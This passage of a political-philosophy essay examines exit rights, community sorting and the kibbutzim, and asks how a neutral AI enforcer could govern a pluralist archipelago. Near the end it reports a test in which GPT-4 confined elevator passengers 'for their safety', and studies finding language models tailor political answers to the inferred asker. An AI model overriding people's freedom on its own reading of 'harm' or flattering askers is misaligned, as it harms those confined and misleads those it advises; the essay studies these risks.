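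Accounts from people who have left support this. Torah Bontrager, who ran away from her Amish family at fifteen and now campaigns against the *Yoder* decision, has described leaving with an eighth-grade education and very little money. She later graduated from Columbia University, so the obstacles could be overcome, though few people would want to go through what she did. In Israel in the mid-2010s, dozens of people who had left ultra-Orthodox communities sued the state for letting their schools omit subjects such as mathematics and English. They complained that they weren't equipped for life after leaving.

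People who go to court or write about leaving are an unusual group, and those who never managed to leave are missing from it.

### What nobody may sign away

In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) argue for self-governing online communities that run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single party can alter. Members could live anywhere, so there would be no border to close, but Hope and Ludlow still found exit difficult to guarantee.

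Hope and Ludlow give the example of someone who has spent her whole working life in one community. Her friends and customers are there, she has paid into its pension scheme, and her savings are in its own currency. She can leave whenever she likes and take the currency with her, but it may be worth nothing anywhere else. Some of what she has earned may be tied to her fingerprints, so nobody could buy it from her. A rival community might match her holdings to recruit her, but it doesn't have to. Hope and Ludlow call these arrangements golden handcuffs. They accept that a community may have good reasons for wanting commitment, but say that choosing badly shouldn't mean "a life sentence in that community."

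Hope and Ludlow also think that people may give up many rights, but not the right to know about other communities. If a strict sect bans music, a member who has never heard any can't understand what she agreed to do without. People who signed away their knowledge of the alternatives would also lose the right of exit, because nobody can decide to go to a place she has never heard of. Hope and Ludlow conclude that even a voluntary slave would keep the right to a basic education and the right to visit other communities, at least virtually, as a free person.

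They accept that such knowledge threatens strict communities but argue that it need not destroy them, since Hasidic Jews, Mormons, Quakers and Mennonites have all survived among neighbours who live very differently.

However, Hope and Ludlow don't require a community to describe the outside world fairly. It may even tell its members that everyone else is depraved. They see no neutral authority that could decide what counts as balanced, so a community may slant the facts but may not block access to them. This rule is much lighter than UniGov's compulsory class, which teaches an official view of the world. It works well for a curious adult, but less well for a child who believes what she hears without thinking to check it.

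Hope and Ludlow suggest that a voluntary slave might have to post a deposit before the slavery began, large enough to start again elsewhere. Deposits would suit the Hutterites better than shares would, because the land would remain common property. If each colony put $20,000 aside for every child born there, nobody who left would be destitute. People expelled from a community also need somewhere to go immediately, but Hope and Ludlow leave open whether the old community, the new one or everyone else should pay for their fresh start.

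### What an AI enforcer would have to do

Some of these conditions are easy to secure from outside a community. Others require the enforcer to go a long way in.

The AI can provide money and somewhere to live without entering the community. If a very productive machine economy paid every leaver's grant, the colony in *Hofer* could have kept its land and its common ownership, and the men could have left with enough to live on. The colony would get a small subsidy, since it would keep the value of the leavers' work while outsiders paid for their departure, but that seems tolerable.

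People can do most of their preparation for life outside after they leave. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* recommends keeping exit rights narrow, adding routes into the wider society, and aiming policy at adults rather than children. An AI could make this far more practical than it was in 1972. It could tutor a woman who had left an Amish district at twenty-five in whatever she had missed, for as many years as she needed, and help her with everyday matters such as renting a flat. The community could go on teaching its children what it liked. But she would still lose years to catching up, and some things, such as speaking the outside language without an accent, are hard to learn as an adult.

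Members need a way to learn about the world outside. The least intrusive is a line that any member can use to ask the AI about it, with a ban on punishing anyone for doing so. This helps only people who already suspect that there is something to ask about, and in a small village everyone would soon know who was using it. The AI could instead speak with each adult alone once a year. Because everyone would have the conversation, having it would reveal nothing, and a frightened wife could ask for help without her husband finding out. But every year the AI would also tell a monk who has vowed to stay for life that he could break his vow, even though he hadn't asked, and some religious orders would consider that an attack on the vow.

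Ensuring capacity would involve the enforcer in children's education. People can't compare ways of life if they can't read, can't work out what a wage would buy, or speak only a language nobody outside understands. The enforcer would have to set a minimum standard, test children against it and act when a community failed. Eight years of Amish schooling might well meet the standard, but a community that taught only its boys to read, and taught its girls to cook instead, would fail. The enforcer would then have to overrule that community on a matter its founders may have thought essential.

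Psychological freedom is the most intrusive condition to enforce. Much of the pressure that keeps people in a community happens at the dinner table, in bed at night or during prayer. To find all of it, the AI would have to listen there. It would also have to decide what counts as pressure. A preacher may tell children that anyone who leaves will go to hell. He may be trying to frighten them into staying, or he may believe it and think it cruel not to warn them. The sermon would sound the same either way, and if the AI banned it, it would be banning a religious doctrine.

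The AI could act only against conduct it can identify without judging beliefs, such as locking people up, depriving them of sleep or food, hiding their documents or cutting them off from everyone else. It would then not help the Hindu wife whose culture runs in her veins, and it probably shouldn't. What she would lose by leaving is an intrinsic cost in Barry's sense, and removing it would require changing who she is or what her community believes.

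But she also has a husband who beats her, and the right to leave is a poor remedy for violence if she can't imagine using it. She needs someone to stop him while she stays where she is. To help people like her, an archipelago must give them some protections inside their communities as well as the right to leave, and each protection limits the community's self-rule a little more.

Mazie concludes from the Amish case that liberals who want to tolerate such groups greatly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, while those who want to make people autonomous underestimate how much intervention that would take. He doubts that a liberal state can use exit as the test for which minorities to accommodate. The trade-off between a real right to leave and self-rule would be just as sharp under an AI. It could intrude more cheaply and tactfully than any human inspector, but a community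 whose children all answer to an outside examiner has still lost some of its self-rule.

The enforcer could choose a stopping point by first offering help from outside and seeing whether more people leave. Suppose 15 percent of a community's young people leave, and 25 percent do once the enforcer offers a grant, a house and a tutor. Then about one in ten had probably been staying because they couldn't afford to go or couldn't have coped outside. If the share leaving didn't change, the enforcer still couldn't tell whether people stayed because they were content or because of the kind of upbringing Okin describes. But it would know that money wasn't the problem before it sent anyone into the schools. The test is imperfect because a generous enough offer would also tempt people who had been happy where they were.

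### People who can't ask to leave

Small children can't use a right of exit at all. A baby whose parents refuse her a life-saving blood transfusion will die before she is old enough to decide whether she agrees with them. Barry says that intervening here isn't specifically liberal, because any state that protects people from injury and death would have to do it. He says the same about genital cutting. Kukathas's position is hardest to accept in these cases, because he relies on the freedom to leave to justify what communities do, and these children don't have that freedom.

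Someone has to decide at what age the right to leave begins. Hope and Ludlow ask whether a community may stop a seventeen-year-old from exploring others, and if so, at what age it must allow this. They don't answer, and perhaps no single age would work. An enforcer could let children speak to it in private at twelve, stay elsewhere for a few months at fifteen, and leave for good at eighteen, but a girl about to be married at fourteen would need to leave sooner.

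Adults can also lose the right to leave, or have it taken from them. Hope and Ludlow discuss the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs for years under a conservatorship, a court order that lets one adult make decisions for another. They say he gave it up when he faced having to testify and hand over his records, and they hope open, permanent records would expose such abuses sooner. Communities in an archipelago would be more tempted to abuse conservatorships, because a community that can't lock up a dissenter might declare her mentally ill instead. Its own doctors and judges therefore can't make the final decision about who is competent to leave. The enforcer would need to examine her itself.

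Severe dementia makes a right to leave hard to apply even when everyone means well. A woman of eighty-five who joined a religious community at thirty, and has been happy there, might put on her coat every evening and say she wants to go home. She means her childhood home, which no longer exists. If the AI takes her at her word, as it should with a healthy adult, it will remove her from the only people she still recognizes. But if it ignores requests like hers, it will sometimes ignore a confused woman who wants to leave because somebody is hurting her.

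Years earlier, she could have named someone she trusted to decide for her, preferably a person outside the community whom its leaders couldn't pressure. Many people never do this, and some outlive everyone they would have named. Without such a person, the AI would have to decide where she should live based on how she eats and sleeps, whether she has bruises, and whether she flinches when a particular person comes into the room.

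## Do communities stay different when people can choose among them?

If people really can leave, communities might grow more distinct as people gather with others who want the same things. Or everyone might move to whichever kind of community works best, until all the communities are alike. Nozick's model allows either outcome, because a community is stable if nobody wants to leave it, and identical communities could all be stable.

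### Shopping for a town

Economists have studied a version of this question since 1956, mostly with American suburbs in mind. The American economist Charles Tiebout started from a problem with public goods, such as parks and police, which benefit everyone in an area whether or not they pay. People have a reason to understate how much they want these goods and let others cover the cost, so a government can't easily tell how much to provide. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), Tiebout argued that towns have a way around this. A family that moves to a town with high taxes and good schools shows what it wants, much as shoppers do by what they buy.

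His model makes seven assumptions:

- People can move freely and have settled preferences.
- They know what every community charges and provides.
- They have many communities to choose from.
- Nobody needs to live near a job. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
- One community's services don't help or harm people in another.
- Each community has a best size, because something in it can't grow.
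- Communities below their best size try to attract people, and those above it try to lose them.

Tiebout uses a beach as his example of a resource that can't grow. Suppose the best size for a town is 13,000 people, who need 500 yards of beach, and the beach is 600 yards long. The town can't double its population, because 26,000 people would need 1,000 yards. Anyone else who wants to live there has to settle for the next best town.

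Tiebout says that people get closer to what they want when there are more communities and the communities differ more. His model treats each town's taxes and services as more or less fixed, and people sort themselves among the towns. It therefore assumes the variety that an archipelago is supposed to protect, which limits its use as an argument for one. Tiebout doesn't ask whether towns that compete for residents will stay different.

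He also considers a more extreme model with an unlimited number of communities and no advantage to living in a large one. Each person could then be their own municipal government, a solution he finds trite. This case shows why pluralism shouldn't be judged by the number of communities alone.

### Which assumptions could an AI make true?

The assumption that everyone lives on dividends may have seemed the least realistic one in 1956, but it might be among the easiest for an AI enforcer to make true. If machines did most of the work and everyone received a share of the income, few people would have to live near a job.

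An AI could also give people close to full information, including the rules and taxes of every community and what thousands of residents thought of living there. It might not need to reach everyone. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of informed movers may be enough to make towns compete, and that everybody else benefits. But people can't learn from a report how they will feel after living in a silent monastery for ten years.

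Making moving cheap wouldn't remove people's attachments, though. Nobody in Tiebout's model has a mother.

Cheap construction would make it easier to provide many communities, but there are only enough people to fill a limited number of kinds. Suppose someone wants five things in a community, each of which appeals to one person in ten. If these tastes are unrelated, about 80,000 of the world's eight billion people want all five, enough for eight towns of 10,000. Someone who wants ten such things may find no one else who wants them all.

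Externalities would remain too. In Tiebout's examples, a town that sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease also protects the next town's trees, and a town with poor policing makes its neighbours less safe. An AI could measure such effects and make communities pay for them, but it couldn't stop neighbours from affecting each other. Moving also creates externalities, because people who leave can make things worse for those who stay. The economist James Buchanan disagreed with Tiebout partly for this sort of reason. According to *The Distance between Buchanan's 'An Economic Theory of Clubs' and Tiebout's*, he thought mobility caused inefficiency and did not produce groups of like-minded people.

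### When everyone ended up in the same place

Researchers can study these choices in a laboratory by letting people move between groups with different rules. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published the best-known such experiment in *Science* in 2006. They divided 84 people into sets of twelve and had them play thirty rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose which of two groups to join.

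Each player then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into their group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members. If all twelve players were in one group, a player got back only about 0.13 tokens for each token they put in, so they always ended up with more by keeping their tokens. But if all twelve put in everything, each would get 32 tokens instead of 20.

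Members of both groups then received another 20 tokens, but only those in one group could spend them on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target.

In the first round, only 37 percent of players chose the group with punishment, and they earned less than the others, about 39 tokens compared with 44. By the last round, 93 percent chose it and contributed about 19 of their 20 tokens, while the few left in the other group contributed about 3. Free riders had done well only while there were enough contributors to benefit from.

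*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities and found the full result in five of them. In Zurich, 97 percent of players ended up in the group with punishment, compared with only 64 percent in Oxford. In Oxford and Warsaw, players in that group didn't earn clearly more than the others.

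So one form won, though less completely in some places than in others. But the setup made this likely. Everyone earned money in the same way, moving was free, and after each round players saw how both groups had done. Nobody could start a third group with milder penalties. The result may also depend on where the players come from. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) documented that many people punish those who behave generously. If enough players did that, people might leave the group with punishment instead.

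### When people wanted different things

Robbett (2014), in *Local Institutions and the Dynamics of Community Sorting*, gave players different preferences. An earlier version of the study, a chapter of Robbett (2011), in *Experiments on the Dynamics of Community Formation*, had 17 sessions with eight people in each. They chose among six locations in each of twenty rounds and paid a small fee to move. A player's payoff in each round was

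A ln(X) − x,

where x is what the player paid towards public goods, X is what everyone in that location paid altogether, and ln is the natural logarithm. For four of the players A was 85, so they gained a lot from public goods, and for the other four it was 5.

If everyone in a location pays the same tax, each player's favourite tax equals A, which is 85 for one type and 5 for the other. All eight players have a reason to live together, because a larger group can fund more public goods. But the players with an A of 85 do better in a group of eight than in their own ideal group of four only if the tax is between about 20 and 228. For the other players, the range is about 1 to 13. No tax is in both ranges, so the two types should split into two communities.

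When players could choose how much to pay, they kept moving. Those who valued public goods most moved to empty locations and paid generously, the others followed, and the generous players moved again. On average, players did worse than theory predicts for eight selfish people who can't move.

Robbett also tested three systems in which everyone in a location had to pay the same amount. In the last five rounds, players were sorted by type about 94 percent of the time. But when each location had a fixed policy, they often settled in one whose tax wasn't the best for them. For the players who placed the highest value on public goods, the tax was about 30 percent away from their best one. Another location had the right tax, but players rarely left a group to move there alone. When members could vote on their location's tax, it was less than 1 percent away from the best one on average.

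Robbett's players formed different communities because they wanted different things, while the players in the *Science* experiment all wanted the same thing and mostly chose the same rules. Communities in an archipelago might similarly copy each other's methods of catching thieves but keep their own ideas about God. This is only a guess, because the experimenters decided what their players wanted, whereas real communities influence what their members want.

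Another experiment in Robbett's thesis gave players a wider range of preferences and made it most profitable for different types to live together and compromise. When policies were fixed, players split into groups with too narrow a range of types. When they could vote, they formed mixed groups, and most reached the best arrangement. Giving members a say can therefore leave an archipelago with fewer communities and more variety within each.

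### How the kibbutzim kept equal pay, and how most lost it

Kibbutz members have had a right to leave since the first kibbutz opened in 1910. For most of the twentieth century they shared their income equally and owned property in common, although any member could move to an Israeli city and keep a whole salary.

*Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off* (Abramitzky 2011) uses census records to examine who left kibbutzim. In the sample, 343 of 1,577 members (just over a fifth) left between 1983 and 1995. Educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. People who joined a kibbutz had previously earned about 20 percent less than people who didn't.

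The right to leave could destroy a community that shares what it produces equally. Suppose three members produce 10, 20 and 30, and could earn the same amounts outside. Each gets 20, so the one who could earn 30 leaves. The other two now get 15 each, so the one who could earn 20 leaves as well.

The kibbutzim avoided this for decades partly because leaving meant giving up a share of the common property. Members could take their skills with them, Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, but not their share of the kibbutz swimming pool. If the common property is worth another 12 a year to each member, the most productive of the three gets 32 by staying and has no financial reason to leave. For many years kibbutzim also discouraged members from earning the national high school diploma and didn't allow them to go to college. By the 1970s members could study subjects the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy,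 but not law.

In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily because inflation made loans cheap. The government then raised interest rates to stop the inflation, and the kibbutzim couldn't repay their debts, so living standards fell. The kibbutzim's shared property was therefore worth less to members by the mid-1990s, when a technology boom raised the salaries that skilled members could earn elsewhere.

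Most kibbutzim responded by letting members keep part of their earnings and share the rest. By 2004 only about 15 percent still shared everything equally. The debts hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, which let Abramitzky (2007) compare them in *The Limits of Equality*. He found that the richer ones kept more equality and lost fewer members. Ideology mattered too, since kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep equal sharing. But wealth explained more of the difference, and ideology had no clear effect on how many people left.

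The kibbutzim that gave up equal pay chose to do so, though some of their members may miss it. In surveys from the 2000s, members of the more equal kibbutzim gave their community lower marks for work ethic but higher marks for social atmosphere.

Equal sharing lasted about eighty years among people who were legally free to leave, which is a good record for such a demanding way of life. But it lasted partly because leaving made people poorer. If an enforcer gave everyone who left a fair share of the property, people would be freer to leave in practice, and equal communities would be harder to sustain. However, if machines did most of the work and skill no longer earned much, skilled members such as engineers would have little to gain by leaving.

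### How many people move, and why

Most people stay in the country where they were born. The United Nations counted about 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024, or 3.7 percent of the world's population. Gallup's surveys for 2023 suggest that many more, about 16 percent of adults or some 900 million people, would settle permanently in another country if they could.

Americans can move between states without permission. About 8.2 million did so in 2022, roughly one in forty, according to the Census Bureau. In the 1950s about one in five Americans moved house each year, mostly over short distances, but by the early 2020s fewer than one in ten did.

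When the Census Bureau asks people why they moved, the most common reasons are housing, family and work. Politics isn't one of the listed answers, so the survey doesn't measure how often it matters, but the other reasons account for so many moves that politics could be the main reason for only a few. Politics seems to have more effect on whether people want to move than on whether they do. In 2025 about one in five Americans told Gallup that they would like to leave the country permanently, and people who disapproved of the country's leaders were much more likely to say so.

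Politics can also affect moves indirectly, through people's feelings about their neighbours. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many Black families from New Orleans moved to Houston. Anastasopoulos (2014), in *A Theory of Partisan Sorting and Geographic Polarization*, found that Republicans then moved away and house values fell. The study covers one city after a disaster, and it is hard to separate politics from race. But it shows people moving because of who their neighbours were, though the local laws hadn't changed.

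If an AI made moving almost free, more people might move to live among others like themselves. In the simulations in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, cheaper commuting makes this easier, and neighbourhoods become considerably more segregated by race and education. An archipelago could end up with many communities that differ in who lives there but have much the same rules.

### Leaving, joining and copying

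The kibbutz evidence suggests that when people can move freely, the communities that ask the most of their ablest members have the most trouble keeping them. A town that taxes its doctors heavily to support its poor will lose some of those doctors to a town that doesn't. If people could choose among communities, there would therefore probably be fewer generous ones than people would like to live in, because a generous community needs its richest members to stay.

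Communities can protect themselves by choosing whom to admit. Applicants to a kibbutz live there for a trial period of a year or two before the members vote on whether to admit them. Since the mid-1980s, a central organization has also screened applicants and turned away those with especially little education or skill. Abramitzky, quoted in The Forward's *Why the Idea of an Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always a Myth*, says it is fair to ask whether "not admitting weak members of society" fits the ideals of equality and mutual aid.

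A community can also keep people out without formally refusing them. *Peer Group Effects, Sorting, and Fiscal Federalism* (Bucovetsky and Glazer, 2010) shows in a theoretical model that rich residents may spend more on local services than they want, so that taxes are too high for poorer people. *Sorting for schools* (2014) argues that rising house prices let wealthier families exclude poorer ones from the education they want for their own children. Tiebout thought that zoning laws and quiet agreements among estate agents could keep a town at its best size. In the United States in 1956, such agreements often kept Black families out of white suburbs.

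Selective admission helps communities stay different, but it disadvantages the people they reject. The enforcer's rules let everyone leave their community but don't require any ordinary community to admit them. Someone rejected by fifty communities may have nowhere to go but a place like UniGov's capital.

Communities also change when their critics leave. Suppose 45 of a village's 100 adults want girls to stay in school longer. They need to persuade six more people to win a vote. If 20 of them give up and move away, the remaining 25 need to persuade 16 more in a village of 80. The village is now stricter than before, although nobody there has changed their mind. When critics leave, communities become more different from each other and more uniform inside. This is worst for people who agree with the critics but can't leave, including the girls.

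The threat of leaving can push a community to change if it needs the people who might go. Many kibbutzim changed how they paid people because productive members were leaving, and the new system also applied to those who stayed. Whether a community reforms or loses the members who want change probably depends on how much it wants to keep them.

Copying makes communities more alike even if nobody moves. Nozick welcomed it as part of his filter, but each copied practice replaces another. Robbett cites a 2003 study by Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf, which found that American communities' policies grew more alike between 1850 and 1990. Moving became much cheaper over that period, which should have led to more variety according to Tiebout's theory. Other things changed too, such as the growth of state and federal government, so easier movement may not be the cause, but it wasn't enough to keep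 local policies different. An AI that told every community exactly what worked elsewhere would make copying much easier.

### Three measures of pluralism

Pluralism could mean that there are many communities, that they really differ, or that people can found new ones. An archipelago might do well on one of these and badly on another.

The number of communities is the easiest thing to measure but the least informative. Israel had 268 kibbutzim in 1995, and Abramitzky gives the same number in his 2011 article. Between those years, most gave up equal pay, one of the main things that had set them apart. Free choice doesn't seem to reduce the number of communities by much outside the laboratory, perhaps because most people stay where they are.

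The evidence on whether communities stay different is mixed. The kibbutzim and American local governments became more like their surroundings or each other. The Amish didn't, and researchers at Elizabethtown College put their population at about 400,000 in 2024, more than twice what it was in 2000. They have large families, keep most of their children and attract very few converts, so little of their growth comes from outsiders choosing to join. Differences seem to last when they concern something members care about more than income, and when leaving is hard. An AI enforcer that made leaving much easier would remove the second condition, and nobody knows how well differences would last with only the first.

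The evidence is weakest for the ability to found new communities. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (Nechyba, 2007) sets out the usual argument that new local governments, like new firms, may form to serve people whose tastes the existing ones don't meet, though a town is harder to start than a firm. Most kibbutzim began in the 1930s and 1940s with support from the Zionist movement, and few have started recently.

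Robbett's players always had empty locations available, but under fixed taxes they wouldn't be the first to move to one, even if it would have suited them all better. An AI could help by collecting conditional promises. If 500 people each told it privately that they would move to a new town as long as 499 others did, it could tell them all on the same day that the town was ready, so nobody would have to move alone.

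New communities also need some protection from later arrivals. When Robbett's players could choose how much to pay, free riders soon joined those who had moved to an empty place and paid for its public goods. Equal taxes stopped this. A real community might want newcomers to share its faith or do their part of the work, and both are harder to check than a tax payment. The enforcer would probably have to let founders choose their members, at least for the first few years, even though that would leave some people with fewer places to go.

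## How could a neutral enforcer come to govern?

An enforcer that lets founders choose their members helps some communities last but leaves some people with fewer places to go, and forbidding founders to choose would do the opposite. Even an honest enforcer that never broke a rule couldn't avoid effects like these, because it has to decide what the rules mean. It might also be the one adviser that everyone in the world listens to. By interpreting the rules or giving advice, it could end up deciding how people live, though nobody gave it that job.

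### No vehicles in the park

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the standard account of why rules need interpreting. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of a rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. The word "vehicle" doesn't settle cases in the penumbra, so a judge has to decide what the rule ought to cover.

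The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought this conceded too little. His example was a working military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but whether the ban applies seems to depend on what the ban is for. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself, as Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Hart's answer to people who think law is mostly guesswork was that some applications of a law are unclear but most are clear, which is why people find most laws easy to follow.

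Hart seems right about most of an enforcer's work. Anyone would agree that a father who chains his daughter to a radiator is coercing her. But a government can grow a great deal through borderline cases. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* complains that the US federal government, which began mainly as a defence and trade arrangement, now runs health, education and welfare programs, and blames President Franklin Roosevelt for using the Great Depression as a pretext.

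Much of that growth came through interpretation. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. A federal quota allowed Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, about 11 acres of wheat, but he sowed 23, planning to use the extra on his own farm. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could stop him, because if many farmers grew their own wheat, they would buy less of it and prices across the country would fall. An enforcer with power over externalities could reason the same way about nearly anything a community does.

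AI systems have the same difficulty with general rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the language model GPT-4 ran an imaginary elevator and had to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed unaware of this then got in and asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors to keep them inside for their own safety, and later let them out because it judged that holding them any longer would do more harm.

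GPT-4 is an old model, but it didn't clearly break its rule. An enforcer whose main duty is to stop people from being trapped could trap them by interpreting "harm" in a way its instructions allow. Translating the rules into a formal language wouldn't remove the problem. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes law that computers can check, still has to deal with what Hart called the penumbra, the cases where it's unclear whether a rule's words apply.

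### Agreeing never to want to leave

Suppose a religious order offers new members a treatment that makes them devoted to the order for life. A 30-year-old woman lives with the order for a year, talks to people who have had the treatment, and agrees to have it herself. Afterwards she is happy and never wishes to live anywhere else. If the enforcer asks whether she wants to leave, she will sincerely say no.

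Nozick's ban on engineered wants doesn't clearly apply, because he was worried about people who design others to serve them, and this woman chose the treatment herself. But if the enforcer allows it, the order gains an advantage over every community whose members can change their minds. If 1 percent of the people outside join each year and nobody leaves, half the population would belong to the order after about seventy years, ignoring births and deaths. Its leaders could also treat members as badly as they liked without losing any.

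If the enforcer forbids the treatment, it imposes the view that people should always be able to change their minds. Many liberals believe this, but someone who wants to give himself to God irrevocably does not. The scope of the ban is also hard to define. Some people take a drug that dulls their craving for alcohol, and most of us would say it makes them freer. A believer may feel the same way about her doubts as they do about their cravings. To allow the drug but forbid the treatment, the enforcer would have to rule that doubts, unlike cravings, are worth keeping.

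The enforcer could require the treatment to wear off every ten years so that she can choose again. That seems the best option, but it isn't neutral either. She asked for something permanent, and once treated she may dread the effect wearing off, much as a mother would dread a pill that made her stop loving her children.

### Neighbours who are too attractive

A farming community has given up most modern technology. A neighbouring community makes AI companions that are funny and patient, remember everything, and will talk to a lonely nineteen-year-old for as long as he likes. They don't lie to him, but one asks when he is coming to visit. Within ten years, half the farming community's young people have moved to the neighbouring community.

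Nozick's design points toward admitting the companions, because his filter depends on communities drawing people away from each other. Alexander's UniGov prevents what he calls "memetic contamination", so the farmers could refuse the companions just as they refuse televisions. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* he expects people to be proud of UniGov because it protects their communities from an otherwise irresistible pressure to conform.

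If the enforcer lets the companions in, communities with the most engaging products will take members from the others, whether or not people live better there. The young man may be lonelier in his new flat than he was on the farm. But if the enforcer keeps them out, the elders decide what a nineteen-year-old may hear. Any community losing members would then have a reason to describe its rival's attractions as contamination, and a tyrant could use the same argument to keep out newspapers.

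The enforcer could ban only companions that manipulate people, but it would then need to define manipulation. A companion that tells the young man it misses him may be manipulating him, but his grandmother may be too when she says the same thing. The enforcer could avoid the problem by allowing only human beings to recruit, but that would favor communities that can spare many members for missionary work.

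### A community that multiplies

Suppose the enforcer gives every person an equal claim to land. That is a little under two hectares for each of the earth's eight billion people, including deserts and ice. A community of 10,000 starts creating digital minds and makes each of them a member. If its membership doubles every month, it will have about 10.5 billion members after twenty months, more than the rest of the world. It will then be entitled to over half the land on earth without having attacked anybody.

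If the enforcer counts all these minds, the communities that multiply fastest will end up with almost all the land, and an order of celibate monks will have to live on a smaller plot every year. If it refuses to count them, it has decided that they aren't people, or aren't people of equal standing. Communities would disagree about that as deeply as they now do about religion. If the minds can suffer and hope as humans do, refusing to count them will leave billions of people with no claim to land anywhere.

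Ordinary births raise the same problem more slowly. The Amish population has more than doubled since 2000, and if it kept growing at that rate, it would pass eight billion in about three hundred years. Nobody expects this to happen, but an enforcer built to last for thousands of years would need a rule for population growth.

The enforcer might instead fix each community's land permanently and make anyone who creates new people find room for them. This would stop the land grab, but it would favour communities that have few children and those that claimed the most land at the start. A girl with nine siblings would start with a tenth of what an only child gets, although she had no say in how many children her parents had.

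### Does a fair rule have to suit everyone equally?

In an earlier chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick answers a similar complaint about the minimal state. Critics might say that it isn't neutral, because by enforcing contracts and preventing theft it protects an arrangement that leaves some people richer than others. Nozick replies with the example of a law against rape, supposing that only men commit rape and only against women. The law would restrain men for the benefit of women, but it would be absurd for a would-be rapist to call it sexist, because the law has an independent justification in people's right to control their own bodies. Nozick argues that affecting people differently doesn't by itself make a rule unfair if the rule has such a justification and exists because of it.

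Other philosophers have given up on treating every way of life equally in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes how John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible because institutions such as schools always influence which ways of life do well. Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion. On this view, the enforcer can fairly tell the farmers that it never promised they would keep their children.

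Nozick's reply works well in the clear cases. A ban on locking people up will hurt communities that can't keep their members any other way, but those communities have no right to complain. But in the three hard cases, people disagree about the independent justification itself. The woman who wants the treatment can appeal to her right to decide about her own mind, and the enforcer that refuses can appeal to her later freedom to decide again. Neither reason depends on who gains from the ruling. Nozick could appeal to his theory of rights, which would probably let her have the treatment, but people who reject that theory would have no reason to accept the result.

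He also asked in brackets, without answering, what to think of a rule that has a good justification but survives because it benefits certain people. In a human legislature, reporters can look for the real reasons behind a rule by reading the debates and tracing the money. An AI might sincerely give the good justification for its ruling when the actual cause was something in its training that nobody had noticed.

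*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that even inaction favors one side, and recommends approximating neutrality instead. An AI could refuse to answer, offer a range of reasonable views, or be open about its own leaning. These methods suit a chatbot better than an enforcer. A chatbot asked about the treatment can set out both sides and stop there, but if the enforcer does the same, the order goes ahead and treats its members.

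### Whose reasons would the AI use?

An AI enforcer would probably descend from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and companies then train them further to behave as the companies want. Most studies find that the models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight of them in political role-play and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored slightly to the right, but not by a statistically clear margin. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with real parliamentary votes and found them left-leaning or centrist, with a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

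An enforcer's moral leanings probably matter more than its partisan ones. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a girl taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders, or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same scenes.

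On average, the models were harsher than the Americans about offences against care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost every company, the judgements of the larger and more capable models were further from the public's.

Loyalty, authority and sanctity do much to hold a strict community together. Suppose a father says he will never speak to his daughter again if she leaves. An enforcer with these leanings would readily see the harm to her but might give little weight to the family's claim on her loyalty, so it would be more likely to call the threat coercion. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, and rating a one-sentence scene is much easier than judging a dispute after hearing both sides. The loyalty gap may also have an innocent cause, since companies train their models to value honesty,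 which often conflicts with loyalty.

Models may not have fixed leanings. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models tend towards the libertarian left, but warns against concluding that every model has a stable ideology. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models the same political questions, changing only what the asker said about themselves. Normally, the models' answers to 500 questions that divide American parties were closer to Democrats' answers 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that fell to 14 to 43 percent.

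Claiming to be a progressive Democrat made much less difference, apparently because the models already assumed the asker was something like one. When the researchers asked the models what an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time.

In an enforcer, this would be worse than a fixed bias, which communities could at least learn about before they agreed to the enforcer, and plan around. The father and the daughter could each ask whether his threat was coercion, and each could get the answer they hoped for.

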